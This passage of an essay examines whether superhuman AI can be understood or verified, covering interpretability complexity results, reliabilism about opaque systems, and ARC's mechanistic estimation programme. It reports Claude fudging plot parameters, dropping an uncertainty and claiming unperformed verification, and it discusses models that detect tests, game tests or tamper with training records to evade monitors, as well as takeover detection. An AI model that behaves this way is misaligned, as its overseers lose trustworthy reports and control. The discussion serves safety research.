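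For neural networks, the same problem is *coNP-complete*. One counterexample refutes a false reason, but no known method can always confirm a true one quickly. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no such method exists. The problem is hard because a neural network can imitate any logical circuit, so a quick way to check every network would also solve all the hard puzzles that people can encode as circuits. *Finding* the shortest sufficient reason is hard even for decision trees, which people often treat as models of interpretability.

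AI recently overturned a related belief about hard problems, the exponential time hypothesis, according to which the time needed to solve a standard logic puzzle called 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI published the proof in October 2026, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recounts. But the results about sufficient reasons don't depend on the hypothesis, and P ≠ NP is still an open question. The new algorithm also doesn't help in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it does an exhaustive search on any problem with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which includes every problem that fits in a computer.

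There are similar limits on finding circuits. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied the problem of finding a small set of neurons that reproduces a network's output by itself. This is hard for a single input and harder if the circuit has to work for every input. Assuming standard conjectures, no fast algorithm can even reliably get close to the smallest circuit. They think this partly explains why circuits that match a network on test data often fail to match it elsewhere.

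These limits apply to every computer, including one that runs an AI interpreter. They are a better argument than compression for Yampolskiy's claim that the problem remains even when the explanation is given to an AI.

However, these results concern the worst case, as Barceló and colleagues acknowledge. There may be no quick method that works for every network, but there could still be one that works for the networks people actually train. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) gives an example in which a model's structure makes checking much easier. A program recognises digits from sixteen blocks of an image, each with four possible values. On 510 test images, eleven of the blocks were enough to recover every prediction, so the claim that the program needs only those eleven would have passed every test. But across all of the roughly four billion possible images, the program needs fifteen.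 For instance, changing only the top-left block, which isn't one of the eleven, can change the prediction.

Simas discovered this by comparing groups of images instead of trying four billion images one by one. This was possible because the program is a decision tree, which sorts all possible images into groups that get the same answer. For an arbitrary circuit, checking whether even one input is unnecessary is coNP-complete.

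Much therefore depends on whether trained neural networks have some structure that an interpreter could use in the same way. Adolfi and colleagues consider this possible but think the evidence so far is against it. They also suggest settling for a less minimal circuit, which a fast algorithm can find. Such a circuit reproduces the network's output on one input and contains at least one neuron it needs to do so, but many of its other neurons may be unnecessary. These might not be much of a problem for an AI interpreter, but they could easily make the circuit too big for a person to follow.

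### Which losses matter

Yampolskiy uses two answers to the question of where babies come from to show what happens when listeners can't understand the full explanation. Adults might tell a five-year-old that a seed from the daddy and an egg from the mommy join together in the mommy's tummy. They might tell a younger child that a stork brings the baby. The first answer leaves out DNA, but a child can still use it to predict correctly where the baby will grow, whereas the second would lead the child to expect a bird to deliver it.

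Yampolskiy sets a very high standard for explanations. They must be 100% accurate and ideally prove that the decision was correct, as when a chess program justifies sacrificing its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in 12 moves. But a mortgage applicant may only want to know why their application failed, and Rao shows that an explanation of a model's behaviour in a limited range of cases can be much simpler than one of the whole model.

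The regulator in Zednik's loan example has to know how the system treats place of birth. An explanation for the regulator could leave out the other 99 facts but would have to include that one, however small its weight. An explanation that names only the two most important facts might be good enough for the applicant but useless to the regulator.

Rao concludes that no system of regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error. This is plausible if "error" means any difference between the explanation and the model. But the regulator in this example only needs the error about place of birth to be negligible.

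Some of the most important questions about a superhuman model have very short answers. Yudkowsky's own example is whether the model was planning to kill us. The answer is one bit, yes or no, so there is nothing to compress. But it is hard to know whether a "no" is true, especially since the model might lie. A rare exception also matters much more here than in a spam filter. If the model behaves badly only on one unusual input, and someone can choose when to give it that input, passing 300 random tests is little reassurance.

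Someone who wants to learn what a superhuman model has discovered might accept a few wrong rows. Their main concern would be that the explanation might leave out the one new idea behind the discovery because they had no concept for it.

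## The view that a good track record can replace understanding

A regulator can approve a drug without knowing why it works, and some philosophers think people can rely on opaque AI systems in much the same way. If they are right, the information lost in explanations of superhuman models may not matter much, because people can judge the models by their results.

### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek (2018) developed this view for computer simulations in *Grounds for Trust* and called it computational reliabilism. They start from the worry that nobody can check every step of a large simulation, so scientists shouldn't believe its result if they have to check every step first.

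They draw on the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman's example is an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes you a good cup today, it will probably make you another tomorrow, whereas a good cup from a bad machine is luck. Similarly, they argue that a person is justified in believing a claim about a simulation's results if the belief comes from that simulation and the simulation usually gives trustworthy results.

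Goldman doesn't require S to know that m is reliable. Durán and Formanek do want scientists to give reasons for thinking so, and they name four sources of such reasons:

1. Verification and validation. In the engineers' narrow sense, verification means checking that the program solves its equations correctly. Validation means comparing its results with measurements.
2. Robustness analysis, which means building several different models and seeing whether they agree. For example, researchers simulated a flu epidemic in Italy in two ways, one tracking individual people and the other tracking regional populations linked by travel. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, and differed by 5–10% on how many people would catch the flu.
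3. A history of successes and failures with the techniques that went into the simulation.
4. Expert knowledge, both of the subject and of the software.

Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge weak by itself and usually put more weight on verification and validation. But climate science has little data to validate against, so expertise has to count for more there. They also accept that each source must itself be reliable, and that they can't say where this chain of reasons ends.

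Even reliabilists require more than good past results. In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) extends reliabilism to machine learning and says that a reliable system must tend to be right across an appropriate range of cases, including ones that haven't come up yet. His example is a network that sorted about 1,850 ID photos into criminals and non-criminals with roughly 95% accuracy. He calls it unreliable because it has no connection to anything researchers know about the causes of crime.

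The verdict seems right, but the same reasoning could lead people to reject a real discovery by a superhuman model. If a model discovered something new about crime, its discovery might not fit existing theories either. A better reason for distrust is that the 95% comes from one collection of photos, in which the criminals' pictures may have differed from the others for reasons unrelated to crime.

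Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, add that the person and the machine have to be reliable together. Their example is a rescue robot that maps radiation for the police. The map was designed for solid radiation sources, so an officer who doesn't know this could misread it in a contaminated laboratory. Most users can't assess such a system and have to rely on independent certifiers. Because the certifiers need to know the main design choices and the likely sources of error, Schmidt and Blatt doubt that reliabilism can do without transparency altogether.

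### Discovery and justification

The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists have since tested the structure in other ways, so they don't need to know whether daydreams are reliable. Philosophers of science call coming up with an idea the *context of discovery* and showing that it is true the *context of justification*. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) argues that a network's opacity does no harm as long as scientists use the network only for discovery.

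One of his cases is about knots, which mathematicians treat as closed loops. They describe a knot with quantities that stay the same however you bend the loop. Some of these are geometric, and others, such as a whole number called the signature, σ, are algebraic. Mathematicians had imagined the two kinds might be connected, but had no clear idea how.

Researchers trained a network to predict a knot's signature from its geometric quantities. Guessing would have been right about 25% of the time, and the network was right about 78% of the time, so there was very probably some connection to find. They then measured how sensitive the network's error was to each input. Three inputs stood out, and they came from just two geometric quantities, λ and μ. This led the mathematicians to define a new quantity, the natural slope, as the real part of λ/μ, and to guess how it was related to the signature.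 They constructed knots that violated the guess, revised it, and proved that for some constant c, every hyperbolic knot K (a large class of knots) satisfies

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) · inj(K)⁻³

Here vol and inj are the volume and the injectivity radius, two more geometric quantities. The theorem limits how far the slope can be from twice the signature. The proof doesn't use the network, so it would be valid even if the network's 78% accuracy had been a fluke.

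You could object that finding the three important inputs was already a bit of interpretability. Duede replies that the inputs were never opaque, and that the researchers could have found the important ones by trying different combinations.

But he accepts that opacity is a problem when people treat the network's output as the finding itself, as with predicted protein structures, or base a medical decision on it. He thinks success on test data usually falls short of what a scientific discipline requires, so he is less optimistic than Durán and Formanek. His defence of opaque models also doesn't cover many things people want from advanced AI. For example, a model that runs a power grid produces actions, and there may be no time to test each one independently before it takes effect.

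### Whether science needs interpretable AI

In *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?* (2022), the physicist Matthew Schwartz goes further than Duede and doubts that people should expect to understand scientific AI at all. He gives the example of top quarks, unstable particles that physicists identify from their debris. The traditional method looks for signs that theory predicts, such as evidence of another particle, the W boson. Networks trained on simulated collisions do significantly better. Physicists can extract a few simple measurements from such a network, but the whole network always does better than those measurements alone. Schwartz thinks the network's value lies in this extra performance, and that the gap between what the interpretable part can do and what the whole network can do will keep growing.

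Other researchers had argued that a machine that understands something should be able to teach it to a person, just as a good scientist should be able to explain an idea to a child. Schwartz answers that a child and a Nobel laureate have practically the same brain, and that we wouldn't expect anyone to teach calculus to a cat. *Is ‘vibe physics’ the future?* (Chua, 2026) reports that he was still doubtful about humans later, when he showed physicists a slide reading "AI will keep getting better and better at physics. We will not."

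The evidence that the gap will keep growing is weak. Schwartz compares the number of parameters in language models with the number of synapses in animal brains, which shows how big the models are but not whether people could learn their ideas. The knot case is evidence against a growing gap. People started with a network that was right 78% of the time and ended with a theorem that holds for every hyperbolic knot, although the theorem gives only a bound, not an exact value.

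Even if Schwartz is right that we will have to do without understanding, doing so may not be safe. Physicists can measure how well a neural network identifies top quarks because they test it on simulated collisions, where they know the right answers. They don't have those answers for real collisions, so they also have to check that the simulation matches reality, and they do that with physics they understand.

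### When a track record is enough

A track record can replace understanding if there are independent tests, if errors show up, and if future cases resemble past ones. Goldman's espresso machine easily meets these conditions, because you can taste the coffee without trusting the machine, you notice at once if the coffee is bad, and tomorrow's beans will be much like today's. The conditions also hold well enough for a spam filter, but it is much less certain that they hold for advanced AI.

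**Changed conditions.** A face-recognition system with an excellent record may start failing when everyone puts on surgical masks. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán 2025) replies that the system was reliable only under certain conditions, and that people should suspend their trust when those conditions change, just as they trust their eyes less in fog. They can trust the system again when the masks come off or engineers have fixed it.

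This is sensible advice, but it only works if people notice that conditions have changed, as everybody could with the masks. The change would have been harder to notice with a network that Durán discusses elsewhere, which predicted how dangerous pneumonia would be for each patient. It rated people with asthma as low-risk, which was accurate because hospitals had been giving them extra care. If a hospital had used the rating to send them home, it would have stopped being accurate, and nobody could have foreseen this from the network's good record. They would have had to know both that the network rated asthma as a good sign and why asthma patients had done well.

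A reliabilist could instead introduce a system gradually, checking its first few decisions of each new kind. This should catch many problems, as long as people can recover from the early mistakes.

**Rare disasters.** The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 37 seconds after launch in 1996. Its guidance software had worked properly on the Ariane 4, but the new rocket had a higher horizontal velocity, and the number representing it was too big for the 16 bits the program set aside. Humphreys argued in a 2020 talk that one sufficiently serious error can justify no longer calling a system reliable, however good its average performance.

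Durán replies that some errors are bad luck and don't recur when you run the program again. If an error does recur, he says people should work out which of their reasons for trusting the system was mistaken and replace it with a better one. He admits that his remedies probably won't cover every case. They also mostly help after the first failure, which is too late if that failure is severe enough.

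Schmidt and Blatt give a better answer, that we should demand more reliability when more is at stake. But random tests are poor at finding rare failures, such as the single wrong row in the parity table. After 10,000 tests without a failure, you can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a model handling a million cases a day would fail about 300 times a day. To lower the limit to one in a billion, you would need about three billion tests without a failure.

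For the worst failures, then, reliabilists need more than a record of successes. They could limit the damage any single failure can do, or use mathematical checks of the program, which Durán says would have caught the error in the Ariane software.

If an AI proposes a fifty-year economic plan, people have to decide whether to adopt it before they can see how it turns out. A reliabilist could point to climate science, where researchers rely on expert judgement and on agreement between different models. But human experts may be unable to judge a superhuman plan, and AI models trained in similar ways may make similar mistakes.

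Schwartz ran into this problem in December 2025, when he supervised Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 through a long calculation in particle physics. He had two other companies' models, GPT and Gemini, check the details. Agreement among the three was usually a good sign, but in a few places all of them missed terms that he then found.

The best reply for defenders of this view is probably to propose breaking the AI's output into pieces that people can test. This works very well for a mathematical proof, which a computer can check line by line, but less well for an economic plan, where sound pieces can still interact badly.

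Some AI models recognise evaluations and behave differently in them, unlike an espresso machine, which makes the same coffee for an inspector as for anyone else. If a safe model and a dangerous one would both pass every test, passing is no evidence of which one you have.

Volkswagen used a simple version of this trick in its diesel cars. Their software recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them, and researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. AI developers could similarly make their tests look like real use, and monitor real use as well. The resemblance doesn't have to be perfect, because a model that recognised 95% of tests and misbehaved in the rest would have less than a 1% chance of passing a hundred of them.

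But a model that misbehaved only when it was *sure* nobody was testing it would be much harder to catch, and more capable models will presumably be better at telling when they are being tested. A model might also wait for an opportunity that testers can't convincingly fake, such as real control over the computers that monitor it. This seems like the most serious problem for the reliabilist. When conditions change, the old record is still good evidence about the old conditions, but a model that behaves well only because it is being tested can make its whole record worthless.

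### Trusting results and trusting the system's own account

Schwartz's calculation also shows why it matters what a track record measures. Within three days Claude had written a draft that looked professional, with plots that matched expectations. When Schwartz read it closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match. In a later plot, Claude left out one source of uncertainty because including it made the error band too large, then smoothed the curve to look nicer. It also claimed to have "verified" things it hadn't checked. The whole paper depended on a formula that was wrong because Claude had carried it over from a different physical system.

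The correct version of the plot looked much like the faked one, so nobody could have told them apart by eye. Schwartz got the paper right by making Claude run the field's standard checks, such as whether the formulas agree with known results in special cases, and by working through the steps himself. He published it in January 2026 and estimates that the paper would have taken three to five months without AI.

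Someone could have good reason to trust a system's results and no reason to trust its account of how it got them. Trust in the results can be based on a proof, a measurement or agreement with a known special case, whereas trust in the account depends on what the system reports about its own work.

A track record can support trust in an account too, but only if people have compared earlier accounts with what the system did. By that standard, Claude's claims to have "verified" something had a poor record. An AI interpreter's reports about a target model need the same kind of record. Researchers could build one by training hidden aims into some models and seeing whether the interpreter finds them. They would then have to hope that it does as well on aims that nobody trained in deliberately.

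## The view that algorithms can verify a model no human understands

Ten thousand tests without a failure can't show that a model fails less than once in a billion uses, and a model that can detect tests might pass them all but still fail in use. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, hopes to calculate how often a model would do something catastrophic without having to see it happen. An algorithm would do the calculation using an explanation of the model's internals, and people might never understand that explanation.

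### Explanations that nobody reads

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) begins with a simple scheme for training a safe model. Developers build a catastrophe detector C, perhaps out of other AI models, which returns 1 if an output of the target model M is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. They search for kinds of input on which M produces catastrophes, and train M to produce fewer. If D is the distribution the inputs come from, they are trying to reduce

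E_{x∼D}[C(M(x))],

the average value of C, which is the probability of a catastrophe. The scheme has two main weaknesses. A model smarter than the detector could fool it, and nobody knows how to estimate this probability when it is very small. Most of ARC's work is on the estimation problem.

ARC gives an example of how knowing a model's structure could help. Suppose C returns 1, indicating a catastrophe, only when three conditions all hold, and each holds on one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Finding one catastrophe by running the model on random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each separately, with about 3 million runs in total.

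Three million runs would produce only about one hit per condition. In roughly three attempts out of four, at least one condition would never come up, making the estimate zero. Using 300 million runs would fix this by giving about a hundred hits per condition, and that is still billions of times fewer than 10¹⁸.

The assumption of independence is a bigger problem. Suppose something makes all three conditions hold at once on one input in a billion. The probability of a catastrophe is then about 10⁻⁹, a billion times the estimate. But each condition has become only 0.1% more common, an increase too small to detect in 300 million runs. The estimate is therefore only as good as the reason for thinking the conditions are independent, and that reason has to come from the network's internals.

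ARC doesn't expect people to follow such reasons in general. It imagines an explanation as an object written in a formal language, which could be as large as the network and just as unreadable. An algorithm takes the explanation as input and calculates the estimate. ARC has also called these explanations "heuristic" because they can treat two quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection, whereas a formal proof has to justify every step.

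Yampolskiy's compression argument doesn't apply to explanations like these, which don't have to be shorter than the model or simple enough for a person to follow. But they don't help someone who wants to understand the model.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture is that an algorithm with a good enough explanation can always estimate a network's average output at least as well as sampling can. Let M_θ be a network with weights θ that turns a string of n bits into a number. In the safety application, M_θ would include the catastrophe detector. An *estimator* G is an algorithm that takes θ, an explanation π and a tolerance ε, and estimates the average output of M_θ. A smaller ε means a more accurate estimate and a longer running time.

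In its first version, the principle holds that every network architecture has an estimator G, and every setting of the weights θ has an explanation π at most a constant factor longer than θ, such that for every ε > 0:

1. G runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²), which is about as long as it takes to run the network 1/ε² times.
2. The squared error of G's estimate is at most ε² · Var[M_θ(x)], where the variance measures how much the output differs between inputs.
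3. G is mechanistic, which roughly means that it works by deduction and not by sampling.

The two bounds come from random sampling. If you run the network on N random inputs and average the outputs, the expected squared error is the variance divided by N. With N = 1/ε², this error equals the bound in the second condition, and the computation required equals the bound in the first. For ε = 0.01, G has to match sampling with 10,000 random runs.

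This version has a loophole, since π could simply state the average output and G could copy it. ARC closes the loophole by giving the network a second input c, the *context*. You could think of c as a user's question and x as the random choices the model makes while answering it. G now has to estimate the average over x for a context drawn at random, and the error bound becomes

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].

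A context of 100 bits has about 10³⁰ possible values, so π is too short to list an answer for each one. It has to contain something that helps with nearly any context, and ARC takes this to be the network's structure.

An estimator that only matches sampling wouldn't find a one-in-10¹⁸ catastrophe, because sampling can't find it either. ARC aims only to match sampling because some networks have patternless parts, where no method can do much better than trying inputs one by one. But it expects an estimator that never does worse than sampling to do far better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure. The safety case depends on this expectation, which the principle of matching sampling doesn't guarantee.

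### Deduction without sampling

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Its 2026 overview, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, gives the rule that you should never assume unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

Suppose a rough analysis suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs. Sampling would give an average of about 1. A mechanistic estimator would return 100/2ⁿ, where 2ⁿ is the number of possible inputs, because the hundred results alone don't justify changing the estimate of 0 for the other inputs. For a large n, this is practically zero. If the network does output 1 every time, ARC believes some short explanation shows why, and the estimator needs that explanation before it can return 1.

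It makes more sense to deny the benefit of the doubt to a model that might behave well only during testing than to a household appliance. ARC applies the same rule to each component of a network.

ARC gives an example of how such a method could keep up with sampling. According to a simple analysis, a circuit with 100 yes-or-no inputs should output "yes" half the time, but it actually does so 49% of the time. Sampling would detect the difference after about 10,000 runs. A difference that large is very unlikely to be an accident, so something in the circuit must be causing it. Perhaps only the first ten inputs matter, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations produce "yes". Given an explanation that shows the other 90 inputs are irrelevant, the estimator can try all 1,024 combinations and get the exact answer with about a tenth as many runs as sampling.

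*Covariance propagation* is a mechanistic method simple enough to do by hand. It describes each layer of a network by the averages, variances and covariances of its activations, where a covariance measures how two activations vary together. It then approximates the distribution of the activations as a bell curve with those values.

Take a tiny network with one input x, which follows a standard bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. It has two hidden units, h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x), and its output is max(0, h₁ + h₂ − 1). The output is therefore how far x lies beyond 1 in either direction. To estimate the average output without running the network:

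1. Work out the hidden units. Each is a bell curve with one half replaced by zero, so its mean is 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399 and its variance is 1/2 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.341. The two units are never positive together, so the average of their product is 0 and their covariance is 0 − 0.399² ≈ −0.159.
2. Combine them. The sum s = h₁ + h₂ − 1 has mean μ = 2 × 0.399 − 1 ≈ −0.202. Its variance is the two variances plus twice the covariance, or about 0.363, so its standard deviation is σ ≈ 0.603.
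3. Pretend that s follows a bell curve. The average of max(0, s) is then μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ) ≈ 0.153, where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area to the left of it.

The true average is 0.167. Sampling would typically take about 650 random inputs to get this close. Ignoring the covariance would give a much worse estimate of 0.238.

The remaining error comes from assuming that s follows a bell curve, when s can never be less than −1. *Cumulant propagation* reduces this kind of error by also tracking higher-order *cumulants*, which measure how a distribution departs from a bell curve, for example by being lopsided. This soon takes a lot of computation, because a layer with n units has about n³ third-order cumulants and n⁴ fourth-order ones.

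### Results on random networks

ARC's best results so far are for untrained networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), Wu, Lecomte and colleagues used cumulant propagation to estimate the average outputs of these networks. They proved that for any fixed number of layers, their best algorithm is about n times more efficient than sampling, where n is the number of units per layer, once n is large enough and the required error is small enough.

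In tests on networks with 256 units per layer, the method was about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling when the networks had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient when they had four. With eight layers, the version that tracked fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling.

The method did particularly well on rare events. It estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error of under 30%, using about as much compute as 5,700 random runs. Random sampling with the same compute would usually produce no such event.

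In earlier work, Wu and Hilton tried to estimate how often small language models would produce a very unlikely word. Searching for inputs that led to the word worked better than extrapolating from the models' activations, the method closer to ARC's current approach. Both beat plain sampling.

Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, compares the programme to a proof by induction. Random networks are part of the base case, because every network starts out random. The inductive step would update the explanation each time training changes the weights, which Hilton expects to be much harder.

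Even the base case, estimating the outputs of random networks, is incomplete. ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd set up a contest, open to any method, to do this for deeper networks. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026), ARC acknowledges that its own methods break down as networks get deeper, but it strongly expects the best possible algorithms to avoid black-box sampling.

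But in the first phase, on networks with 32 layers, the strongest published entries ran the network on very evenly spread inputs and saved time by skipping units that almost never activated, according to a participant's digest, *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026). The best new mechanistic estimator had 77% less error than ARC's third-order method, but still about eight times as much as running the network on evenly spread inputs.

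However, that estimator used only about 0.2% of the computation the rules allowed, so mechanistic methods may still be a good choice when computation is limited. Their problem in deep networks seems to be that nobody knows how to use more computation to make them more accurate. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* describes a second phase, which closed on 17 October 2026. Its networks are four times as wide and half as deep, which should suit ARC's methods better.

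### A trained network with 432 weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *AlgZoo* (2026), a set of very small models, as a challenge to itself and other researchers. The models have between 8 and 1,408 weights and are trained on simple tasks, such as finding the second-largest number in a list. ARC treats an explanation of such a model as a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy.

One of the models has ten weights and reads two numbers, so the second-largest is the smaller one. The model chooses between them by comparing two scores. ARC showed that the difference between the scores always has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the inputs and a₀ and a₁ are positive. The values of a₀ and a₁ depend on which of several wedge-shaped regions the pair of inputs falls in. In all but two regions, these values guarantee the right answer. In those two, a₀ and a₁ are equal to within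 about one part in 2,048, so the model can be wrong only when its inputs are almost the same. ARC calculated from this that the model fails on about one in 13,000 pairs, which is very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs to estimate the rate as accurately.

ARC also has a test of whether an explanation is complete, which it calls *surprise accounting*. You count the bits of luck the explanation still relies on, where one bit is as surprising as calling a coin toss correctly. For the ten-weight model, checking the signs and sizes of the weights used 14 bits, comparing coefficients in the easy regions used 4, and the near-equality in the other two regions used 22. The total of 40 bits is plausibly about as much as training had to put in, so the explanation seems complete.

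ARC more or less understands a model with 32 weights that finds the second-largest of three numbers, but not one with 432 weights that does the same for ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. The researchers worked out what a few of the larger model's units do. For example, one roughly tracks the largest number so far, and others compare the latest number with the largest of the rest. They used this idea to build a model by hand that is right 99% of the time. But most of the remaining units have too many connections to analyse this way, and the researchers couldn't use what they knew to estimate the trained model's accuracy well.

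In August 2026, Paul Christiano announced his return to ARC as executive director in *Returning to ARC*, and told a reader that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. Another reader replied that a private tool had already calculated the 432-weight model's accuracy from its weights, and that the result agreed with a random sample to six digits. That agreement is suspiciously close, because a random sample has its own error. The reader's summary also left out how much compute the tool used, which matters because ARC's challenge is to match sampling with the same amount of compute.

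A model with 432 weights is billions of times smaller than the largest language models. ARC replies that its researchers analysed these models largely by hand, as a warm-up, and that the eventual method must be an algorithm that can use as much computing power as training does. The plan is reasonable, but nobody yet has such an algorithm for any trained network that is hard to analyse.

### Finding the explanation

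The matching sampling principle is only the claim that a good explanation exists. In *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, Hilton (2025) recommends three posts of objections by David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher. The first is about how anyone would find such an explanation.

ARC proposes building the explanation while the network is learning. It conjectures that for every training algorithm there is an explaining algorithm that tracks the same training run, takes about as long, and produces a good enough explanation. A model would then cost developers roughly twice as much, which ARC considers a small expense for avoiding catastrophe.

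Algorithms may need to monitor training as well as study the finished network. Most cryptographers believe you can scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn anything from its code except what it outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like that, analyzing them wouldn't help, but an algorithm that had monitored training could have recorded each piece of structure as it appeared.

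A reader of *Returning to ARC* wrote that this sounded like a bet on P = NP. Christiano answered that it isn't really related to P = NP, and he seems right. The problems that Barceló and colleagues proved hard require certainty about every possible input, whereas ARC wants a good estimate of an average. Sampling already provides such an estimate with little compute, but it is difficult to get one by deduction.

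However, ARC doesn't require the estimator to *check* the explanation. Suppose training tries out many random networks and keeps the one with the strangest average output. The explaining algorithm can record that this happened, but it may have no short proof that the average is strange, so the estimator has to use the record without checking it. ARC argues that this is fine because the guarantee covers the whole procedure, so the estimates would be accurate on average across training runs.

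This kind of verification differs from checking a proof line by line. People would have to trust a mathematical result about the explaining algorithm and trust that the algorithm monitored the training run without interference. A model that could tamper with its own training records might evade the verification.

ARC reported substantial progress in 2025 on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. But *A Mike's-Eye View* acknowledges that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure and using it in an estimate, and that continued failure to do so would be a major warning sign.

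### What an explanation of a chess program could answer

A reader of *Returning to ARC* asked Christiano what it would mean to explain a chess program such as Stockfish. He replied that the explanation should let you predict how often the program beats another one from a given position, with less computation than playing the games, though you would need an explanation of the opponent too. It should also identify what the program's good play depends on, so that you can look for positions where that fails and the program plays badly.

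A person could not learn chess by reading the explanation, because no part of it would describe the rules in a form people can read. If you could pose a precise mathematical question to which the rules were the answer, you might be able to extract them from the explanation.

The reader then asked how you would find out that a program had stopped trying to win. Christiano said that no output would show this directly, because the word "trying" would not appear anywhere. But if you asked for the probability of a win, it would be lower in the games where the program wasn't trying. Whatever "trying" is inside the network, it affects the result, so an explanation that predicts the result has to include it.

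The same would apply to a model that was planning to take over. People would ask how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated an incident, and that probability would jump when the takeover attempt began. The answer to Yudkowsky's question about whether a model is planning to kill us would be a probability, and people could act on it without ever reading the model's plan or knowing what it was thinking.

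You could get the same answers from a black box, but only by playing the games or carrying out the investigation. ARC's method would only make the answers much easier to get, but this matters a great deal for a catastrophe, because measuring its probability by observation would mean letting it happen.

### Deciding what counts as a catastrophe

Christiano pointed out that his example wouldn't work if a model took over so cleverly that people wouldn't notice even if they investigated, because the probability of their finding something wrong would stay low. He suggested asking what people would find if they shut down all the AI systems and investigated at the most damning moment. He thinks answering this question would solve most of the problem, though he calls it far from bulletproof.

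Another reader objected that you can't tell whether a network is aligned from its internals alone. For example, whether an employee did what the manager wanted depends on what the manager meant, what they were wrong about and who else was affected, and you can't learn any of that by examining the employee's brain. Even with a complete mechanistic explanation, someone has to decide which question to ask.

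Christiano replied that ARC would take the problem in stages. It is now working on questions with exact mathematical definitions. Next would come things people can observe, which are still fairly easy to define. The hardest are things we can only point to indirectly, such as whatever causes our observations when a diamond is present. He has ideas about these but no complete account. *A Mike's-Eye View* calls the choice of what to align a model to the most neglected part of the agenda. It suggests relying on what the user would eventually judge to be good, but a model might then just influence that judgement.

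ARC also has to specify which inputs the estimate covers. The mathematical results use inputs from a known distribution, but nobody can write a formula for everything people will type into a chatbot. ARC proposes using ordinary statistics for the inputs and mechanistic analysis only for the model, because training might have shaped the model's weights to fool us, while nothing has shaped the world's data to do so. That assumption about the data is plausible for most users' questions, but less so when the inputs come from attackers or other AI systems.

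*Mechanistic anomaly detection* is a proposed way to handle cases that nobody defined in advance. Suppose a coding model normally passes its tests by writing code that works, but one day passes them by changing the tests. The results look the same, but a different mechanism produced them. An algorithm that had an explanation of why the model usually passes might detect that this explanation doesn't account for the new result and raise an alarm, even if nobody had thought of that kind of cheating.

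If this idea worked, it would detect both deception and cheating on tasks. But *A Mike's-Eye View* reports that nobody has managed to state it as a precise mathematical conjecture, and ARC has mostly put it aside while it first tries to explain why models do well.

A reader also asked why a model that games its tests wouldn't learn to game its explanation instead. Christiano replied that a score based only on behaviour in training can't distinguish such a model from a well-behaved one, whereas a mechanistic estimate can account for what the model would do elsewhere. This is an advantage if the estimate is accurate, but developers would use it to train the model, which would favour any model that exploited the estimate's errors.

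### Christiano's odds

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes the programme as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. If simulated billiard balls keep ending up on one side of the table, people expect to find a reason, and in essentially every such case they eventually have. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls this the "no coincidence principle". Christiano sees no reason for neural networks to be an exception, since they are just more complicated, and thinks the first bet is very likely to be correct.

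The second bet is that explaining a phenomenon isn't much harder than finding it. Mathematicians found and explained many phenomena by hand. Training finds far more complicated ones automatically, and Christiano hopes a similar search could find their explanations. He gives this less than even odds.

A stronger version of the matching sampling principle is false. The squared error of sampling falls as 1/N after N runs, so adding up the errors for every N gives a total that grows without limit, like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …. ARC had conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always does strictly better than sampling, with errors that fall fast enough to keep this total finite. In December 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample and proved that it was one. They also found several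 problems where the faster improvement is possible, including estimating how many solutions a random logic puzzle has. The original principle, which only requires matching sampling, is still open.

Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. He still thinks the work is worth doing, because he sees a 20–30% chance that existing methods of aligning and controlling models will break down before then, and few people are working on a replacement. He estimates that ARC could reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

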